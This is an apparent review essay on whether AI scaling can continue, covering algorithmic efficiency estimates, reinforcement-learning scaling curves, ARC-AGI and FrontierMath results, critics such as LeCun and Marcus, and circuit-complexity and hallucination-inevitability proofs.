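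They found much of the rest when they varied the size of the models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap widens because the two designs follow power laws with different exponents. If the old design's loss above the floor falls as C^(−p) and the new one's falls as C^(−q), with q larger than p, the gain in efficiency grows as C^(1 − p/q), where C is the compute the old design would need. Transformers with and without the post-2017 improvements had nearly the same exponent, so those improvements raised efficiency by about the same factor at every size.

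Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 levels of compute. At that level, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352× gain, the rebalancing of parameters and data that produced Chinchilla gave 3.7×, and everything else gave 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. Measured logarithmically, the first two made up 88% of the total, and both gains grow with scale.

The paper extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the compute to which the paper applies them. Epoch AI also quotes a gain of 2.23× a year from the study, but the current version gives 2.1×, which roughly halves the total over eleven years. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap with Transformers.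 The direction of the result is better supported than the multiplier, since the gap was already widening within the range they tested.

### Why the credit can't be divided

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). He supposes that mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, improves efficiency by 1.1× in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4× in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

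Suppose a developer starts with the old design at 10^20 FLOP and ends with the new one at 10^25, increasing effective compute 400,000-fold. If the developer scales up first, scaling accounts for 100,000× and the new design for 4×. If the developer adopts the new design first, the design accounts for only 1.1× and scaling for about 364,000×. Both accounts are correct, but they assign a factor of 3.6 differently because that part of the gain requires both the new design and the added compute.

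The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the developer has invented nothing new. Someone who sees only the first figure could easily mistake the effect of more compute for a steady series of new ideas.

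Davidson asks whether ideas could drive progress if compute stopped growing. To find out, he suggests that companies train each year's new methods with the previous year's compute. In his example, this test reduces an apparent yearly gain of about 3× to 2.5×. He guesses that companies already measure progress over short enough periods for the correction to be small, but he has no company data to confirm this.

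*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the same situation, with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers while AI systems take over more of the research. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it does not test the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found. For now, the case for progress through ideas alone is about as uncertain as the efficiency estimates.

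Data is hard to classify because more text counts as scale, but choosing better text takes ideas. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the best text available in 2025 helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. They measured performance on multiple-choice tests, and the data that helps with those may differ from the data that helps with programming or long pieces of work.

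Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design mattered little. Larger runs tend to become numerically unstable and run out of memory, and much of the work on design went into preventing this. An invention of this kind may save almost no compute in a small experiment, but a large run would fail without it. Their account is probably the most natural way to describe the past decade, in which new ideas made more compute usable and were worth having because that compute was available.

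### Reinforcement learning and time to think

In 2020, scaling a language model meant pretraining a bigger one on more text. The meaning widened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* described how accuracy rose with the compute spent on each answer. Developers could now also scale the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason this way. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3.

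This was a new method as well as a new way to use compute, and it relied on earlier scaling. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward. When every attempt fails, the training program has nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, sixteen attempts have less than a 2% chance of including a success. If it solves the problem in 5% of attempts, the chance is 56%.

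Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring what more reinforcement learning buys. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, and fitted this curve to the share of attempts that succeeded:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis, with slow gains at first, then fast ones, then almost none.

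Their best recipe had a ceiling of 61% and a steepness of about 2. If a model starts at a 20% success rate and reaches 40.5%, the midpoint between that and the ceiling, after 2,000 GPU-hours, then ten times the compute takes it to 60.6%. Another tenfold increase adds only 0.4 points. A power law for the failure rate, fitted to the 40.5% and 60.6% results, would predict 74% after that second increase.

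The ceiling A depends on the model and recipe, unlike the floor in the Chinchilla formula. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% with one early recipe by using more precise arithmetic in the final layer. Longer chains of thought also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. So a developer who runs out of gains from reinforcement learning can go back to making the model bigger.

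They chose the S-curve because it fitted their results more reliably than a power law. When they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, it closely predicted performance at 100,000. But this is only a doubling, whereas developers extend pretraining laws across several orders of magnitude. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show that theory can justify either an S-curve or a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis over part of a training run. Each curve's accuracy in predicting later performance depended on the training problems and the test. A straight line must eventually bend because success rates can't exceed 100%, but nobody can yet say in general where.

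Cheng and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or makes a model use existing ones more often. On mathematics, it usually improved first-attempt success but reduced the number of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, one trained model raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In a separate comparison, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's sixteen attempts at the same question, though the original might have used those strategies if given more attempts. These results don't support a universal ceiling set by pretraining, but they do show that training can improve a model's first answers while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts.

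### What moved the benchmark scores

Sceptics of scaling have often cited the ARC-AGI tests, because François Chollet designed them to require skills a model could not have memorised. In the first version, the solver infers the rule behind a coloured-grid puzzle from a few examples. As Chollet wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2024), scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to just 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Pretraining grew rapidly in those years, so the sceptics had good evidence that bigger models of the same kind would not solve the puzzles.

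OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times the inference compute. The extra compute added about 12 points, or roughly 5 for each tenfold increase. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, which probably helped. But the jump from earlier models came from new training and more inference compute, and Chollet said that intuitions about AI would have to change.

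ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in March 2025. The winners of that year's competition scored 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters, which they trained on synthetic puzzles and trained further during the test. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90%, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 that month. The winners' 24% is not a fair baseline for the large models because competition entries had to run on limited hardware. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from size, training or inference compute.

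ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a good first-time human player. The scoring program divides the human's actions by the model's and squares the result, which can make a steady gain in efficiency look like a sudden leap. A model that finishes every level scores 4% if it takes five times as many actions as the human, 25% if it takes twice as many, and 63% if it takes about a quarter more.

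| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Best score at launch |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | New model |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | New model |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | New model, developed after the test's format was public |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Surrounding software |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | New model, ARC Prize's standard software |
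| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Surrounding software |

Each new model may have changed in size, pretraining and reinforcement learning at once, so outsiders can't say which of these produced its gain. The Decoder suggests reinforcement learning on similar puzzles as a plausible cause of Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3, while ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, attributes it to better reasoning. Both could be true. But Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way. This is a reason not to treat the whole ARC-AGI-3 gain as general ability.

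The effect of the surrounding software, known as a harness, is clearer because the model stayed the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, while OpenAI's kept it and summarised older material when the conversation grew too long. Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls the improvement a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so OpenAI must have started from a higher baseline of its own.

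ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from 3 September 2026, gives results for both kinds of software. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes Astra chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, still the ARC-AGI-3 record at the time of writing, with a second harness that preserved its internal reasoning between actions and condensed long conversations. The 37-point gain came without a larger model or further training.

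Inference compute also made a difference, but only with the standard harness. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum with that harness lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. With the second harness, Astra scored at least 98% at every effort level from medium upwards. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the like-for-like comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

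Some harnesses contain the solution to a task, so a high score reflects the programmer's work more than the model's ability. With a harness written by hand for a known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but rejects software built for the test. By that standard, Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate result for a complete system, though it doesn't measure the model alone.

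Scores also rose sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, put the best score at launch in July 2025 at about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problem set between those dates, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI credits the model as a whole to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

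Developers never relied on pretraining alone, so anyone who predicted in 2024 that it would not solve such tests has not been proved wrong. But those who predicted that language models would stall on these tests were wrong. The two predictions sounded almost the same at the time, so sceptics and enthusiasts can both claim they were right.

### The sceptics and the defenders

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose work in 2012 helped start the scaling era, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. In remarks quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he says the field has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers", because scale is already so large. He still expects researchers to keep relying on it. A laboratory could provide evidence against him by multiplying its compute without changing its methods and getting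 a leap as large as those of 2026, but nobody has published such an experiment.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI because predicting raw words or pixels is the wrong way to learn about the world. He proposes systems that compress what they observe into an abstract representation, discard irrelevant detail and predict the consequences of actions. The Transformer article compares about 50 hours of supervised driving for a teenager with more than 200 million miles for Waymo's self-driving system, which is not a language model.

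Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 counts against LeCun's position to some extent. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described a common failure in which models understood the local effect of an action but formed a false picture of the game. Astra wrote out the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand, and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Those rules are an explicit model of a small world, which LeCun expected a system like Astra to be poor at building. But the games are simple and turn-based, and a language model that learned to drive after a few dozen hours of practice would be much stronger evidence.

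The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks are unreliable outside familiar cases, and that AI needs to combine them with the explicit manipulation of symbols, as in algebra or a computer program. The benchmark gains since then are hard to reconcile with a general halt in progress. His claim that AI needs this combination is harder to test, because current models write and run programs, and Astra turned games into logical rules. Marcus could count this as support, while a defender of scaling could reply that the network learned to use symbols without anyone building them in. Evidence against Marcus would be a network that became reliable on unfamiliar problems without such tools, while persistent failures on simple variations of familiar tasks would support him.

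Those who expect scaling to continue rely mainly on the growth of its inputs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms, and concludes that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Patel's older argument, in *Will scaling work*, is that models can generate their own training data as long as they judge reasoning better than they produce it, much as a person can spot a mistake in a proof they couldn't have written. Results from reinforcement learning have since supported part of this argument in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The argument is weaker in subjects where answers are hard to check. The case for continued scaling would be weaker if scores on new tests stopped rising while compute, data and investment kept growing.

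Growth in inputs may end before then. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* forecast that compute growth would slow by around 2029, as investment or chip factories reached their limits, with a guess that AI progress might slow two or three years after that. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains from ideas also depended on growing compute, efficiency gains would slow too.

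## What a network of fixed depth can compute

A Transformer of any size performs a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a token. It consists of layers, each of which holds a list of numbers for every token in the text. To update a token's list, a layer first mixes in information from other tokens' lists, an operation called attention, and then passes the result through a small network. Each layer updates all the tokens at once, but the layers run in sequence because each uses the output of the one before. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it produces its next token after 96 rounds of computation, whether the user requests the capital of France or the result of a thousand-step calculation.

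This arrangement is a large part of why scaling worked. An LSTM reads tokens one at a time, so a developer can't spread that work across many chips, while a Transformer in training processes the tokens in parallel. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) suggest that this parallelism also limits what the network can compute, and that any equally parallel design will have a similar limit. They call this a potential weakness of scaling itself. Their theorem covers every setting of the parameters and any fixed number of layers, so it is good support for the premise that limits hold at every size.

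### Threshold circuits and TC0

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a simple kind of circuit can reproduce whatever a Transformer computes in a single pass. Each gate in the circuit takes ones and zeros as inputs and outputs a one if the number of ones reaches a set threshold, and a zero otherwise. The number of gates may grow with the length n of the input, for example as n² or n³. But the depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same however long the input is. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve.

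One gate in such a circuit can tell whether most of a row of n bits are ones, and two layers of gates can tell whether the number of ones is odd. The first layer has a gate for every threshold from 1 to n, so if three bits are ones, gates 1, 2 and 3 fire. The second layer has one gate, which checks whether more odd-numbered gates than even-numbered gates fired. Sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers are also in TC0.

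*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The mathematician builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and joins the circuits together. Attention, which averages over the whole text, is the part that needs gates that count. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the finished circuit. The proof assumes that each number inside the network has about log n bits, enough to record a position in the text but not the whole text.

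### Following the cups

Suppose a performer hides a coin under one of five identical cups and then swaps pairs of cups n times. A prompt lists the swaps by position, followed by the question of where the coin ends up. If the coin starts in position 1 and the swaps are 1–3, 2–3, 3–5 and 2–4, it moves to 3, then to 2, stays there during the third swap, and ends in 4. Tracking the coin this way takes n sequential steps.

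A team could finish sooner by combining swaps. One person works out that the first two swaps together send position 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Meanwhile, another combines the last two, and a third then combines the two results. Each round halves the number of moves left, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, as the logarithm of n, but it has no upper limit. Nobody has found a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size that works for every n.

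NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows as log n. As *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) explains, the problem of always finding the coin is complete for NC1, which means that a shallow circuit can convert any other problem in the class into a problem about cups. A fixed-depth method for the cups would therefore work for all of them. The same difficulty arises in tracking pieces through a list of chess moves or variables through a computer program. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) compares it to working out who is meant by a phrase such as "the child of the enemy of Ann". *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves completeness for the literal version, in which a system watches five or more moving objects on video. The difficulty disappears with four cups, because a shallow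 circuit can exploit the structure of rearrangements of four objects.

These results concern a system that is right every time. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) calculates how often a shallow circuit can be right when it has to compute the final order of all five objects. The circuit can rule out half of the 120 possible orders by counting the moves that take an odd number of swaps, but it has to guess among the remaining 60, so it succeeds one time in 60 on random rearrangements. In a closely related task where almost all the moves leave the objects where they are, a shallow circuit gets nearly every case right. A task that is impossible in the worst case may therefore be easy on the inputs that people actually provide.

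The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a Transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is short. If one layer could do one round of combining, ten of GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for 1,024 swaps. Fixed depth alone doesn't explain why a large model fails to track more than a few dozen swaps.

### What written steps add

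A model that writes down the coin's position after each swap doesn't need a shortcut. Each new token goes through all the layers again, and later passes can read what earlier ones wrote, so each pass only has to look up the latest position and the next swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports an experiment with rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, the trained models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Models that wrote out the partial results did far better.

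The 2022 theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that what such a model can do depends on how many steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only as log n, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can follow the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

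The proof has the model imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. A Transformer has no tape, but each token it writes can record one step of the machine: the symbol written, the direction of movement and the machine's new internal state. To take the next step, the model needs the symbol at the machine's current position. It adds up all the recorded movements to find that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. A machine that runs for t steps therefore takes t tokens. Conversely, a conventional computer can simulate this process in roughly (n + t)² operations, so a model that writes a polynomial number of tokens can't solve problems outside P.

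The limit on a single pass therefore holds at every model size, but chain of thought gets around it by restoring the step-by-step computation that researchers gave up when they replaced LSTMs with Transformers. This partly supports the critics of scaling, because a deeper model that answers immediately would probably never have been enough. But chain of thought uses more inference compute, which is also a form of scale.

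The Turing machine construction can require a lot of text and computation. A procedure that takes n² steps on an input of length 1,000 needs a million tokens, which is about as much text as some leading models could hold in 2025. A procedure that takes n³ steps needs a billion. The model also has to look up all the earlier tokens for each new one, so a million tokens involve about 500 billion look-ups every time attention runs. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the model's inability to erase tokens it has written. A computer can overwrite its memory, but a model's text only gets longer, so the space it needs grows with the total work. Software that condenses a long conversation, as in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, frees some of that space but may discard something the model needs. Another option, which *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*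 (2025) reviews, is to run the same layers repeatedly before producing a word.

The number of steps a model needs seems to depend heavily on the problem. *LLM Complexity* (2026) measures how accuracy rises as models write more tokens, and finds that the order of difficulty among problems is much the same for models of different sizes and designs.

Merrill and Sabharwal also distinguish between representing a solution and learning it. Their positive result shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may never find them. The negative results also apply to learning, since training can't find parameters that don't exist. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) narrows the gap by proving that reinforcement learning can teach a Transformer to reason in steps by scoring only its final answers, though this requires the right training data.

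### Sikka and Sikka on agents

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin Sikka of Stanford University drew a much stronger conclusion from the limits of a single pass.

1. To process a prompt of N tokens, a model carries out about N² × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers for each token. The amount is the same whatever the prompt asks.
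2. Many tasks take more operations than that. Listing every string of k tokens from a set of n takes n^k steps, and the usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³.
3. Nobody can complete a task in fewer steps than it requires. For this they cite the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, by which a computer with enough extra time can solve problems it could not solve before.
4. Agents run on the same models, and so do agents that check the work of other agents.

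They conclude that when a prompt contains a task of order n³ or higher, a language model or an agent "will unavoidably hallucinate".

The claim about work per token is broadly right, but its formula, N² × d, greatly underestimates the work for short prompts. Sikka and Sikka report that a small Llama model always performs about 109 billion operations on an input of 17 tokens. For that model d is 3,072, so the formula gives less than a million. Nearly all the work comes from multiplying by the model's three billion parameters, which the formula leaves out. But the amount of work is still fixed for a given input length, and the rest of the argument depends only on that.

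Matrix multiplication is a poor example of a task that exceeds the limit. A prompt that contains two n-by-n matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so by the paper's own formula the model performs at least 4n⁴ × d operations, which is more than the n³ that the usual method needs. Faster methods exist, and nobody has proved that multiplying matrices takes much more than n² steps. Listing all the strings takes exponential time on any computer, so it isn't a weakness of language models in particular.

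The argument fails mainly because Sikka and Sikka compare the work a model does in one pass with the work a whole task requires. A model that lists a million strings makes millions of passes, one per token. Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that a Transformer can carry out any n³ procedure if it is allowed to write roughly n³ tokens. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because a single step may itself be too complex for one pass. The Turing machine construction answers this by breaking every step into smaller ones that a single pass can handle. They also object that real token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. That is often true, but developers can raise those budgets, so it doesn't prove a limit on what models can do in principle.

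Tools weaken the argument further. A model can write ten lines of code that multiply two matrices of any size, and a conventional processor then performs the n³ operations. Sikka and Sikka's conclusion covers agents, which are usually defined as having such tools.

Sikka and Sikka claim that verifying an answer to an n³ task generally takes at least n³ steps. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. To check whether C is the product of A and B, one can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and test whether A(Br) equals Cr. If C is wrong, the test exposes the error at least half the time, so 20 repetitions miss it less than once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, that takes about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. Sikka and Sikka's own example is checking that a salesman's route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing the route with every alternative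 would take about 10^17 comparisons, but a method from 1962 can do the check in roughly 400 million steps.

The argument still supports a warning about models that have to answer without tools or enough tokens. Much of the press coverage went further. Geekweek's *AI zderzy się ze ścianą. Udowodnili, że nie może rosnąć w nieskończoność*, a Polish report from January 2026, said that AI would hit a wall and that researchers had proved it could not grow forever. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed and reported that Vishal Sikka had told Wired that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". With that concession, Sikka gives up the conclusion about agents, unless an agent means a language model with nothing attached.

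*The ceiling problem*, a column in Financial Express, defends the argument. It says that scaling, using agents that check one another's work and retrieving outside documents all raise the ceiling without removing it, and that organisations should combine models with conventional software, formal verification and human experts. The advice is sensible, but every computer has a ceiling in this sense, so an employer needs to know how high it is. The column also warns that a model won't detect when a task is beyond it, which would be a serious problem but doesn't follow from any theorem about computing time.

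### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Researchers have often cited experiments on two simple tasks as evidence that models run into such limits. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply whole numbers. It got 59% of the answers right when both numbers had three digits, and 4% when both had four. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match fragments of calculations they have seen in training and do not learn the general procedure. They also found that GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal cite this finding, which does look like a sign of limited depth.

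But multiplication is in TC0, so the theorem gives no reason to expect this failure. Yuntian Deng and colleagues confirmed the point a year later in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They trained GPT-2 Small, a model with about 117 million parameters, to multiply with written steps, then removed the steps a few at a time. It ended up multiplying two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. GPT-4 was much larger but lacked the right training.

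In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles of adjustable difficulty to test models trained to reason at length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. The reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy collapsed on harder ones, at around ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference.

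Marcus took the results as support for his view that models recognise patterns well but often fail when a problem goes beyond their training. Sikka and Sikka cite them too, as evidence that reasoning models don't escape the limit they describe.

The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Anthropic's Claude Opus as a joke, and later admitted that it contained mistakes. It correctly pointed out that some of the larger versions of River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, have no solution, and that Apple's team had counted the models' failure to solve them as errors. The rebuttal also argued that long solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and that models did well when asked for a program that prints the moves. The output limit explains only some of the failures. If writing a move takes ten tokens,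 Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the solution with 12 disks but not the one with 13, and the models were already failing at ten disks.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models easily solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the unsolvable versions were removed, but still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Their software gave a small model the rule for choosing a move, prompted it for one move at a time, and accepted each move only when it had a clear lead in repeated votes. No single move was too hard for the model, so the earlier collapse came from the difficulty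 of keeping a long list of moves free of mistakes, and external software could prevent it.

A February 2026 test of GPT-5.2 shows more directly how much the written steps matter. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) used short, abstract problems that the researchers could lengthen, such as the majority problem of deciding whether most of the bits in a list are ones. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing as the lists grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect on every problem, and its token use grew in proportion to problem size, as the paper's theory predicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, also improved, but it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on some lists of 101 items and got only about three-quarters of the longer majority questions right.

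A single threshold gate can answer the majority question, so the question is well within TC0. GPT-5.2 in one pass therefore fell far short of what theory allows. Trained models can fail on problems far below the limit that a theorem sets, and better training or more written steps may fix those failures.

### Proofs and conjectures

Many of the limits on a single pass depend on unproved conjectures. The relevant complexity classes form a sequence, each containing the one before: TC0, NC1, L, P and NP. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only as log n. NP contains those whose correct answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Most theorists expect the classes to differ, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still unknown whether even TC0 and P differ. If they are equal, fixed-depth circuits could follow the cups after all.

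| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| One pass, with numbers of about log n bits, stays within TC0 | Proved |
| One pass, with numbers of a fixed number of bits, cannot answer the majority question at every length | Proved |
| One pass cannot name the winner from every position in Hex, on boards of every size | Proved |
| One pass cannot follow five cups through any number of swaps | True if TC0 and NC1 differ |
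| One pass cannot always tell whether two points in a network are connected | True if NC1 and L differ |
| One pass cannot always tell whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent | True if TC0 and P differ |
| With polynomially many written steps, an idealised Transformer solves exactly the problems in P | Proved |
| Polynomially many written steps are not enough to find the shortest route through any set of cities | True if P and NP differ |
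| Whatever polynomial limit a developer sets on computing time, some problems in P need more | Proved |

The proved limits are the less worrying ones in practice. The majority result applies to lists so long that the network's numbers can no longer represent the count. Hex on very large boards is probably too hard for any computer. The idealised Transformer that can solve every problem in P differs slightly from real ones in how it rescales its numbers and which tokens it can attend to.

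Researchers still run into the same obstacle. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how to infer what a student has mastered from a tree of prerequisites. It proves a limit for a restricted kind of circuit but leaves the question open for TC0, and so for Transformers. Even less is known about everyday tasks such as writing code, answering questions or summarising a document. According to *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026), no one has proved a non-trivial minimum for the number of tokens a model needs to do any of these.

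## Errors that more data cannot remove

Theorists have argued that some errors would survive any amount of scale. Some of their proofs concern questions that no algorithm can settle, however much compute it has. Others concern facts that the training data don't determine, which a model can't recover by writing out more steps, or patterns that would take too long to learn. Only the proofs about facts the data don't determine, which are statistical, predict how often a model will be wrong.

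### Questions that defeat every program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, adapted a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a table that lists every model down the side and every possible question across the top, and contains the answer each model gives. Now define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on down the diagonal. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

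| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Every model gets at least one question wrong. The same construction works for an infinite list, such as all the models that run in polynomial time. The list can also include every stage of every model's training, so further training doesn't help. To make each model fail infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose an answer to each question that differs from the answers of every model up to that number in the list. The answer to question 100, for example, differs from those of the first 100 models, and model 5 is wrong on every question from the fifth onwards.

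The weakness is that the construction defines the correct answers based on the models' answers. It proves that every model fails on some conceivable set of correct answers, but not that it fails on the actual answers in chemistry or French history. A computer can work out the correct answers in the construction, so some program that isn't on the list gets them all right. Xu and colleagues reply that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one. But nobody has shown that the correct answers to the questions people ask differ from the models' answers in the way the construction requires.

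The halting problem doesn't have this weakness, because its correct answers don't depend on any model. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Mohsin and colleagues use this to prove that any model that always answers yes or no to such questions must be wrong on infinitely many of them. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a program could check a table of corrections before running the model, and so solve the halting problem.

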